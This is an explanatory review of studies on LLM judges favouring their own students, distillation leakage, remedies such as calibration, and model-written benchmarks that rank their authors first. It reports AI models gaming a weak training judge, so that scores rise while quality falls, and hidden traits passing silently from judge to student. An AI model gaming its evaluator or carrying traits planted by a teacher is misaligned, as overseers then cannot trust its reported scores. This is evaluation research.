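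In one example from the experiment, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 36.8%, a gap of 18.3 points. The score is 18.4%.

The score doesn't show which judge is right. If people would choose student G 60% of the time, judge G is accurate and the whole gap is judge M's error, but if they would choose it 45% of the time, the error is all judge G's. The score is 15% in both cases. It would also be 15% if the judges had different but defensible standards, for instance if G rated thorough answers higher and had taught its student to write them, while M did the same with short answers. Whether we should call this bias depends on what the chatbot's users want.

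### Which pairs disagreed

The table shows the scores averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude-3.5-Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge in a supplementary experiment.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude-3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
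| GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude-3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The larger effects are big enough to matter. If GPT-4o and Gemini were equally biased and the students equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge added about 12 percentage points to its own student's win rate, which could turn a 50% tie into the ferry company's 62% win rate.

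In the main experiment, the scores for all pairs that included Gemini were unlikely to be due to chance, but the score for GPT-4o with LLaMA could be. Three repetitions with the Mistral students gave nearly the same results. Changing the wording of the judge's instructions had a larger effect. A new prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% but slightly lowered their AlpacaEval score, from 18.4% to 16.5%. The bias also appeared in Chinese, where the same two judges had an average score of 32.1% with a Qwen-3-8B student, compared with 25.7% in English. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

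The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA do not show that these judges are unbiased, because two judges with the same preferences would also get a score of zero. If both favored numbered lists, and only GPT-4o's student wrote them, both would prefer this student by the same margin, so there would be no gap between the judges to measure.

The results with Claude suggest that at least one of the near-zero scores results from effects that cancel out. Suppose each judge adds a fixed bonus for its own student, and no bonus is negative. The score for a pair of judges is then the sum of their two bonuses. GPT-4o and LLaMA sum to about zero, and so do LLaMA and Claude, so all three bonuses must be near zero. GPT-4o and Claude should then also sum to about zero, but their score was 10% to 12%. One possible explanation is that LLaMA may like other teachers' styles better than the style of its own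 student.

In their one check against human judgment, Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions and took the majority verdict on each. Measured against these verdicts, Gemini was the most biased toward its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This helps show which judge is biased, but a win rate from 100 comparisons has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the order of the judges is less certain than the finding that Gemini is biased.

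### Distant relatives and other ways of training

Because of the cost, the researchers ran most of their further experiments only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the highest score for Mistral.

A test of inheritance added a generation between the judge and the student. GPT-4o trained a Mistral student, that student wrote the training answers for a new Mistral student, and GPT-4o judged the new one. A parallel test used Gemini in place of GPT-4o. The score was 19.3% when the second generation used the same prompts as the first and 22.3% when it used different ones, compared with 23.6% when the judge had taught the student directly. A company could therefore have this problem without using GPT-4o as a teacher, if its teacher was an open model trained on GPT-4o's text.

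The effect was weaker when the teacher and judge were different models from the same family. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash as teachers and GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro as judges. It fell to 2.8% when the judges came from earlier series, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro. Differences in design and training data may explain the drop, as Li and colleagues say, but the earlier models are probably also worse judges. A judge that picked answers at random would give every student 50% and show no favouritism, so inconsistent verdicts pull the score toward zero. Separating the two explanations would require a distantly related judge that is as good as the closely related one.

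The score also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, the usual form of distillation, gave the 23.6%. In a second version, the student first learned from human-written conversations and then wrote two replies to each prompt. The teacher only chose the better reply, and the researchers trained the student to favour it, a method called direct preference optimization. The score was 5.2%. In a third version, the researchers did not train the student but put four of the teacher's answers in its prompt as examples. The score was −2.7%, which shows no sign of leakage. Most of the effect seems to come from learning to reproduce the teacher's text, although some may remain when the teacher only chooses between the student's replies.

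Smaller students tended to have higher scores. Among the LLaMA-3 students, the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. The trend is loose, since the Qwen-2.5 student with the highest score (35.4%) had 3 billion parameters and was not the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns features that recur in every answer, such as the format. If so, this would particularly affect companies that distil to get a small model.

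The researchers replaced part of the training data with human-written answers or with answers from a mixture of other models, so that the original teacher supplied 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the data. The score fell as the teacher's share fell, but they found no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

### What the judges respond to

Li and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise their students' answers, which might lead them to favour those answers, and found that the judges did little better than guessing at best. They asked each judge whether a student it had taught wrote a given answer, and which of two answers came from its student. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o was right 41% of the time on single answers and 52% on pairs, and Gemini 53% and 44%. LLaMA was right on only 30% of the pairs.

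But the students are easy to tell apart. The researchers trained BERT, a small and much older language model, to predict which of the three students wrote each answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The teachers evidently left traces in their students' writing, and a judge can respond to such traces without being able to identify their source.

To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers before judging. It removed the style, the format or the characteristic wording, with instructions to preserve the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For LLaMA and Gemini it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without either style or format, and hardly at all without the wording. (A newer Gemini served as judge here because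 the original was no longer available, so the starting scores differ from those in the table.)

This is fairly good evidence that surface features account for part of the bias. It probably overstates their contribution somewhat, because one model rewrote everything and may have made all the answers sound more like Qwen. More similar answers should reduce any disagreement between judges. Even so, at least half of the original score remained after every kind of rewriting.

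The bias was smallest in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and larger in writing and programming. It was also smaller when a judge's explanation concerned completeness than when it concerned fairness. For the ferry company, this suggests that a judge that knows the timetable is more likely to be biased about a reply's tone than about whether it gives the right departure time.

### Attempts to correct the judge

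To test the remedies, the researchers used existing human-labeled comparisons in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured *error bias*, which is how often GPT-4 wrongly chose its relative's answer minus how often it wrongly chose the rival's. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly chose its relative's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons where people preferred the rival's, and wrongly chose the rival's in 12 of 100 where people preferred the relative's. The error bias would be 30 minus 12, or 18 points. A judge that errs equally often in both directions has an error bias of zero, even if it makes many mistakes.

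| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| One fixed correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction fitted to each kind of comparison | 7.3 |

The warning didn't help, which makes sense if the judge doesn't recognise its students. It is more surprising that paraphrasing failed, since removing the style had halved the leakage score for one pair of judges. The two experiments used different judges, answers and measures, so it is hard to say which result to rely on.

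Only the last remedy, *contextual calibration*, clearly worked. It estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and subtracts that bias from new verdicts. The developer needs such a set, which a company with a new kind of chatbot usually doesn't have. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

An error bias of 17.8 shows that when GPT-4 disagrees with human verdicts, it mostly favours models related to it. This is evidence about whose verdicts are right, which the leakage score could not provide. But the relationship may not be the cause. A judge unrelated to Vicuna might make the same mistakes if, for example, it overrated confident answers and Vicuna wrote more of them than its rivals. Ruling this out would require testing an unrelated judge on the same comparisons.

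### How far the finding reaches

All the main judges date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable models. Better judges may be less influenced by style, but experiments on the old ones can't show this. The dental hygiene project used recent models and found no sign of favouritism toward students of Claude, but its design could have missed a constant bonus in their scores.

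Unlike most chatbot use, the tests mostly consisted of one question and one answer. A conversation about a missed ferry may take six turns. Over several turns, the judge sees more of the teacher's style but also more evidence of whether the passenger got her seat, and either could affect its judgment more.

Another difference is that both students in the main experiment had a teacher on the panel, so the score combines two possible biases. The ferry company's current bot may not be related to any of the judges. In that case only one bias applies, and if the two biases were equal, the distortion would be about half the score.

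Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in public rankings. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, while LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, uses human votes. Among about 40 models that appear in both, three versions of Vicuna ranked on average 1.33 places higher with GPT-4 as judge than with human voters. Such a small difference in three closely related models is very weak evidence of leakage. The controlled experiments provide much stronger evidence.

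### Using a different judge for the final test

The obvious precaution is to choose a judge from outside the teacher's family. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) did this for a small model that summarises and labels news articles. The teacher was a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Three judges, from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, marked the summaries without being told which system had written them. They compared every summary, including the teacher's, with the full article, not with the teacher's version. This also removes the risk of rewarding the student for repeating the teacher's mistakes.

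By this measure, distillation closed 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained student and the teacher. Chaganti also gave the judges 30 summaries paired with the wrong article, and they rated none of them faithful. This shows that the panel did not ignore the articles completely. But a judge could pass this check and still miss a single invented detail in a good summary, and the study has no human labels to compare with the judges' ratings.

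Even in this careful design, the DeepSeek teacher is related to two model families. It is a Llama model trained on the outputs of a much larger DeepSeek model, so an unrelated judge would have to come from outside both families. Most people call the teacher deepseek-r1:8b, which leaves out Llama.

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to programs that rank children's stories by how well they fit a given culture. A Llama model scored the training stories, and a Yi model, from a different developer, scored the final test stories. The researchers never used the Yi model's scores to train or choose a program.

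Their results show that a program's measured advantage can nearly disappear when the judge changes. One program learned directly from the Llama judge's scores. Under the Yi judge it scored 0.577, where 1 means that the best stories are at the top in the right order, while shuffling the stories at random scored 0.571. The researchers think the program had learned the Llama judge's quirks. A second program, which they describe as a student of the first, scored 0.771, but they also say in one place that it was not trained on the stories, so its success is hard to interpret.

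Nahhas and colleagues call their framework free of leakage, but they acknowledge that Llama and Yi were probably trained on much of the same web text and may share its assumptions. They also don't report how the programs would have scored under the Llama judge, so the study can't show how much scores would have been inflated without separating the judge from the teacher.

#### When the judge does the training

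In many projects, a judge helps train the student directly. The student writes several replies to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. Training pushes the student toward the judge's preferences even though the student is never trained on text the judge wrote.

When a student is trained against a weak judge, it can get worse even as the judge's scores rise. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, and the scores they gave the students rose very high. A much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated the same students lower and lower as training went on. Its scores dropped furthest when the training judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. Students trained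 with reasoning judges reached a higher peak before they too got worse. A developer who looked only at the training judge's scores would have kept training long after the student began to get worse.

Other experiments found much less damage:

- *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) replaced its evaluation judge, GPT-5-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new training method still had the best average, 55.07 against 54.24 for the runner-up, and led on the same four of five measures.
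- *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) switched from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-4.1 and found that its method still came first on all four benchmarks.
- *Autorubric* (2026) had used a Gemini model both to train and to evaluate. Under an independent GPT model, the trained student again averaged 0.795, but the untrained one scored higher than before, at 0.772, so the improvement shrank. The researchers had also generated new replies for this test, which could account for some of the change.

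*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a shared judge inflates the result. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, each with a different judge, and tested them on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was one of the five training judges and also marked the test. They then had GLM-5.3-Flash, from an unrelated family, mark the same answers. The models trained with OpenAI's judges lost the most points under the second judge. The one trained with GPT-4o-mini fell about five points from 33.9 out of 100. The models ranked in a similar order under both judges, and the researchers' proposed method, which combines two judges, came first both times.

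Part of such a drop in score may only mean that the new judge is stricter, but strictness alone should affect all the students about equally. The students of OpenAI's judges lost more, as one would expect if they had learned to produce answers that the original judge scores highly. As with Vicuna, the ranking seems more robust than the score.

In the same experiment, a visible habit passed from judge to student. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, they averaged 4,742, and 97% were long enough to reach a 4,000-character limit, compared with 16% for the student of a Gemini judge. All the judges used the same marking criteria. A penalty for length during training with GPT-4o-mini cut the answers to less than half their length without lowering the score.

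### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a judge can pass on a trait that, unlike long answers, no reader could find in the training text. They build on earlier work on *subliminal learning*, which showed that a model with a preference for some animal can pass it on to a student through lists of numbers.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote the lists of numbers itself and the judge only compared them. Both were copies of the same Qwen model, but the judge was given an instruction saying that it loved, for example, cats. The student wrote five lists for each prompt, and the researchers calculated how much more probable each list was for the judge with the instruction than without it. They labelled the list with the largest difference as better and the list with the smallest as worse.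 They then trained one copy of the student on these labels and another with the labels reversed.

With direct preference optimization, the first copy gave cats a higher probability than the reversed copy did on 82% of the questions about its favourite animal. The figure was 96% for lions but only 52% for pandas, no better than chance. The effect became unreliable when the judge chose between two lists in writing, which is more like how an ordinary judge works. The figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the preference moved in the wrong direction if it moved at all. A judge whose preference came from training did better with lions and pandas, but not with cats.

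In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores as the reward for training. Their students, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, wrote lists of numbers or made-up words. The judge was the student's base model with an added preference for one animal. Each list's score was its log-likelihood under the judge, a measure of how likely the judge was to generate the same text. Training compared eight responses to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above their average.

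To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference by

ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c),

where the sum runs over the lists c, A(c) is how far the judge's score for a list lies above or below the group's average, k(c) is how much the student's preference shifts toward the animal when that list becomes more likely, and η is the step size. A trait gets through if the lists that the judge overrates also happen to push the student toward the same animal. With invented words, the judges favoured letters from their own animal's name. With numbers, each animal came with a slight bias toward larger or smaller ones.

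The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, text and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students too often broke the rules for the lists. The trait reached the student in 17 of the remaining 46, by a criterion under which about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. To check the cause in two of the combinations, they removed only the part of the reward on which judges with different animals disagreed. The students changed as much overall as before, but the trait no longer reached them.

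The effects are small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the student rarely named a different animal in its answers. When Kim and Choi replaced the animals with a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, an effect was detectable at some point during training in seven of twelve combinations. By the end it was detectable in six, and in two of these the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The student's choices about how to describe itself shifted by at most about one percentage point.

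The experiments detected no transfer of hidden traits when the judge came from the other model family, or when it was a larger model, even one from the student's own family. Preference leakage, by contrast, passed easily from GPT-4o to a Mistral student, presumably because any model can learn a visible style by copying it. Hidden traits seem to transfer only when the judge and student are nearly the same model, so using an unrelated judge in training may be enough to block them.

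For now this is a minor concern for someone evaluating a chatbot. Most judges give a score or a choice, whereas the clearest results come from calculated probabilities. Neither team tested whether the judge later gave the student's ordinary answers higher scores, so the idea that hidden traits inflate scores as a shared style does is still a conjecture.

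## Experiments in which a model writes the test

Even an unrelated judge has to use the test it is given, and in the ferry company's case the teacher wrote it.

### What a held-out set leaves out

Developers hold back part of a dataset to test whether a model has learned something more general than its training examples. In a synthetic dataset, that something is the teacher model's way of writing conversations. The held-out conversations have the same topics, phrasing and errors as the training conversations, and the same gaps. A student model can therefore score well just by imitating the teacher. The 200 held-out scenarios for the dental hygiene coach have this weakness.

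The passengers the teacher writes understand every reply the first time, so neither the training set nor the test contains a misunderstanding. A real passenger who is told that check-in for the 18:00 boat closes at 17:30 might answer, "Great, I'll be there at ten to six," and a good agent would correct her. If the student handles 90% of ordinary conversations well but only 30% of those with a misunderstanding, it scores 90% on the test. If one real conversation in ten includes a misunderstanding, its success rate in real use is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. Ten times as many test conversations from the same teacher would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to 84%.

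Models playing the user leave out misunderstandings and unclear messages. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) took 25 long conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4.1 write the user's side of the last 30 turns. The real users averaged 0.48 misunderstandings and 0.60 unclear messages per conversation, while GPT-4.1's users had none of either. The judge model that counted these tends to flag too many messages as unclear, so the 0.60 may be somewhat high. In customer service, *TRACER* (2026) found that model-written users also lack typos and unfinished sentences, while real customers are terse and give information bit by bit.

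A held-out synthetic test can exaggerate a system's quality and barely reflect a large improvement. Speech recognition shows this clearly because a transcript is right or wrong regardless of a judge's preferences. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a system trained on artificial children's voices got 2.1% of the words wrong on new artificial voices and 16.4% wrong on real children. Adding real recordings to the training data cut the error on real children to 9.2%, but the error on artificial voices only fell to 1.9%.

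A model judge may not detect that synthetic test conversations are less realistic than real ones. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), medical experts and a DeepSeek model rated 50 real and 50 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. The experts' average scores on each criterion ranged from 9.67 to 10 for the real conversations and from 7.51 to 8.49 for the synthetic ones. DeepSeek's ranges overlapped, at 8.78 to 9.18 for the real conversations and 8.40 to 9.06 for the synthetic ones.

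### Three models that each ranked themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured how much a model gains from writing its own test, and how much more it gains from marking it too. They studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mainly on translation, which has established quality measures. The main experiments covered translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, for which models have relatively little training text.

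Each model played three roles in turn:

- As test writer, it wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated them, and MetricX-QE, a separate program built to rate translations, scored the results.
- As judge, it scored translations of 200 texts per language that people had written.
- In the combined role, it wrote the 200 texts and also scored the translations.

The researchers turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. If θ(A, B) is the average rank of model A when model B is the writer, the judge or both, then

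self-bias of A = θ(A, A) − average of θ(A, B) over the other models B.

A negative number means that a model ranks better on its own benchmark than on those of the other two. These are the average ranks in the combined role:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
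| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. Each of the three models came first on its own benchmark, although they cannot all be the best translator. Claude came last on both of the other benchmarks. The order of models this close in quality changes easily. On Gemini's benchmark, for example, only 0.04 of a rank separated GPT-4.1 from Claude.

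Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the other models' rankings are not ground truth. If Claude really were the best translator, its benchmark would have the right winner and the other two would be wrong. The measure shows that the benchmarks disagree in ways that favor the models that wrote them, but it doesn't show which benchmark is right.

Self-bias in the three roles was as follows, averaged over the four languages:

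| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes the test and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The first row matters most to the ferry company because an outside program did the scoring. The models still tended to do better on their own texts, so replacing the judge does not remove all of the bias.

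Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. All three models showed significantly more bias when they both wrote the test and judged it than when they only wrote it. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias in the combined role than when they only judged. The judging experiment used different texts, so the researchers do not treat its figures as directly comparable. Still, there is much better evidence that judging adds to the bias of a self-written test than that writing the test adds to the bias of a judge. Only Claude's combined bias was larger than the sum of its two separate biases.

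### Why a model does well on its own texts

One explanation is that models avoid writing sentences they cannot translate. They could do this in the main experiment because they wrote each text together with a reference translation. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translations, its own error score on them was 8.49, compared with 2.73 when it wrote both. The other models' error scores also rose, but by less than one point. Writing a translation alongside may also have made Gemini's Bemba more coherent, which would help any translator.

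This can't be the whole cause, because the bias remained when the models wrote only the source texts. In Bemba it was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on repetition. The models were told to vary topic, length and style, but each model's texts resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. Some texts broke down into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole run as a coherent, fluent remark about "various other activities". By the researchers' definition, 22.3% of Gemini's texts broke down in this way, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

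Gemini was slightly better than the other models at removing the repetition from its own faulty texts when translating them from Bemba. The repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, compared with 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's. But faulty texts cannot explain Claude's self-bias, because Claude wrote none.

The researchers then tested whether more varied texts would reduce the bias. From each model's 200 texts in Bemba and Aymara, they selected the 50 most similar to the rest and the 50 least similar, measured by shared sequences of characters. They also picked 50 at random. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, the results were:

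| Texts selected | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

When the researchers changed the variety of the texts, the bias changed too, which is better evidence than a correlation. Choosing the most varied texts removed Claude's bias but left most of Gemini's and GPT-4.1's. Selecting texts this way also requires a developer to generate four times as many as the test needs.

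The filter helped less when the model was also the judge. Between the most similar and the most varied texts, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.400 to −0.250, but Claude's shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. This makes sense, because more varied questions don't reduce a judge's tendency to favor its own answers.

The bias also depended on the language the models wrote in. When they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction, and some were positive. Xu and colleagues attribute this to proficiency, arguing that a model that writes a language well has more ways to say something and so relies less on a few habits of its own. They found only tiny differences for Chinese to English, but all three models scored nearly full marks there, which left almost no room for bias to show.

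### From translation to chat

A translation study is evidence that a model that writes a test may favour itself through the questions alone. There is no obvious reason for this to happen only in translation, since a chatbot can also find it easier to answer questions phrased as it would phrase them. But the effects may not be the same size for a chatbot, because a translator must preserve the content of a fixed text, while two good replies to a passenger can have different content. Much of the translation effect also came from poor writing in Bemba and Aymara, and a current model makes few such mistakes in English.

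Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the combined role with questions like those that visitors put to Chatbot Arena. Each model wrote questions from a given topic, style and difficulty, and then scored all three models' answers from 1 to 6. Self-bias in three of the four languages was:

| Language of the questions | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | +0.005 |
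| Korean | +0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

The researchers describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean and much stronger in Bemba and in Aymara, the fourth language. This is a fair summary for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so poor command of a language is unlikely to explain it. Developers working in English may therefore have the problem too. Estonian, the ferry company's language, is probably between Korean and Bemba in how much text the models have seen, but none of the languages studied shows how strong the bias would be in Estonian.

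Even this experiment differs considerably from the ferry company's case. Each test item is a single question with no follow-up, and one of the English examples is a riddle in verse about "Albion's ledger", which few people would type into a help window. The models also wrote tests for themselves, not for students they had trained. A student could have the same advantage, since it was trained to answer messages written in the teacher's style, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

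### Errors in the answer key

The tests in these experiments had no stored answers for the judge to use. When a model also writes the answers, its mistakes add another source of bias. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared seven models on tests the models had written themselves and on tests written by people, and found that these mistakes were the largest source of bias.

A model's own test may be easier than a human-written one, so Yuan and colleagues divided the model's accuracy on each test by the average accuracy of a group of models on that test. Suppose a model gets 72% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, and 55% on a human-written one, where the group averages 50%. Its relative scores are 1.2 and 1.1, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.1. A positive number means self-favouritism here, unlike in Xu and colleagues' measure. The average self-bias was 0.103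 in mathematics and 0.058 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

The researchers changed one part of the test at a time to separate the causes. They had a model rephrase human-written questions to see whether its style raised its score. They had it supply the answer key for human-written questions to see whether its mistakes in the key raised its score. To isolate the effect of its choice of topics, they kept the model's questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini rephrase them and supply the key, as a cheap substitute for people.

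| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The biases from the three sources add up to more than the total, so the sources evidently overlap and their exact shares mean little. But wrong answers in the key are clearly the largest source. A model tends to make the same mistakes when taking the test as when writing the key, so those mistakes are scored as correct. This suggests that a company with little money for human work should spend it on the answer key before the wording of the questions.

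Silencer, the researchers' remedy, has several models write the test together. They pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions, and see one another's answers before settling the answer key. The procedure then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test's, and recalculates the weights until they stop changing. The average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Silencer used about 30% more tokens.

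Most of the improvement came from the simplest step, mixing the models' tests in equal parts. In mathematics, pooling, rephrasing and checking together reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, mixing then reduced it to 0.022, and weighting reduced it to 0.014. A developer could get much of the benefit by dividing the test writing among several unrelated models.

Mixing works because the models' biases differ, so it can't remove a mistake that they all make. The weighting could make such a mistake worse, because it favours agreement with the majority. The share of correct answers in the key rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so Silencer reduced the advantage from wrong answers more than it reduced the number of wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues tested Silencer on mathematics, MMLU-Pro and commonsense questions, all of which have a right answer. For dialogue, *MEDAL* (2025) also divides the work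 by having several models play the users, and then has people check what the models wrote.

### When model-written tests rank systems correctly

Developers often need to know only which of two systems is better, and they can still learn this from a test that is too easy for both. The evidence for using model-written tests this way is much more favourable.

When the three large models in Xu and colleagues' study tested weaker systems in Bemba, all three ranked Google's Gemma3-27B first, Mistral-Large second and Qwen3-32B third, with average ranks of about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. GPT-4.1 was harsher on Qwen than the other two were. Xu and colleagues conclude that such tests remain reliable when the test writer is far better than the systems it tests. The ferry company's situation is similar, since its student and its current bot are probably both weaker than the teacher. But the student learned from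 the teacher, and the study does not describe any of the three weaker systems as having learned from the models that tested them.

Other fields have similar results. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models notice when a scientific paper and its computer code disagree. Models' results on planted discrepancies correlated at 0.94 with their results on real ones. The researchers recommend the planted ones for ranking models and the real ones for measuring how good a model is. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, found that search engines scored higher on model-written queries, and that engines built on GPT gained from tests GPT-4 had written or marked. The ranking of the systems was affected less than their scores, but the study had only 82 queries, 31 of them written by models.

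A model-written test does not always rank models in the same order as the original. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, then removed the faulty questions. On DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities, all five models they tested scored higher on the new version, but their order stayed the same. GPT-4o rose from 61.7 to 84.8 out of 100. On CondaQA, which is about negation, GPT-4o went from last place to first. GPT-4-Turbo fell from second to fourth on the test it had written, so self-bias is not the only thing that can change a ranking.

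People did not notice the problem when they read the questions. When 16 language researchers compared the two versions, they often preferred the model's questions, which followed the instructions more closely. Gill and colleagues suggest that the human-written questions are harder because people follow instructions less strictly and are more inventive.

The study closest to the ferry company's situation is *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, by Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), on chatbots that look up passages in a company's documents before they answer. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections. For two of these, they also had questions from real users of a software company's internal assistants. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

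The researchers first varied how many passages the chatbot looked up. On measures that compare its answer with a stored one, the two kinds of question produced similar rankings, with an average τ of 0.84 for BLEU and 0.67 for two others. When they kept the look-up settings fixed and changed the language model that wrote the answers, the rankings often disagreed, and τ was sometimes negative. They suspect that the phrasing of a question affects different models' writing styles differently, and that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on the questions it wrote.

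The numbers are rough because the first experiment ranked only four systems. With six pairs, one in the wrong order reduces τ from 1 to 0.67. Still, the results suggest that the ferry company could use model-written questions to decide how many pages of its rules the bot should consult, and keep real passengers' questions for choosing between the student and the current bot. It should also expect the model-written questions to be too easy. Those in the experiment were more specific than real users' questions and could often be answered from a single passage, while the real ones needed more.

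A test can also be so easy that it doesn't separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared tests that different models wrote from the same kind of source material. The ranking from Llama-4-Maverick's test had a correlation of 0.923 with the ranking from human-written questions. On GPT-4.1-mini's test, nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.276 with those on the human-written questions. A developer can at least detect this failure without human labels.

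### Testing the measure with damaged text

Model-written text can also test a scoring method instead of a chatbot. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* tests automatic measures such as BLEU this way. A model rewrites a correct answer at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe fabrication at level 5. A good measure should give lower scores as the damage increases.

To test whether this procedure picks the right measures, the researchers used datasets of answers that people had already rated. For each measure, they calculated how well its scores followed the human ratings and how well they followed the damage levels, then correlated the two lists of results. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the measures by damaged text gives the same order as ranking them by human ratings.

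The method worked well for question answering. When Qwen 3 did the damage, the correlation was 0.96 in both Czech and Slovak and 0.82 in Ukrainian. Rewording the instructions made little difference in Czech. This is encouraging for a company that works in a smaller language, although results were weaker in very small ones such as Hausa and Zulu.

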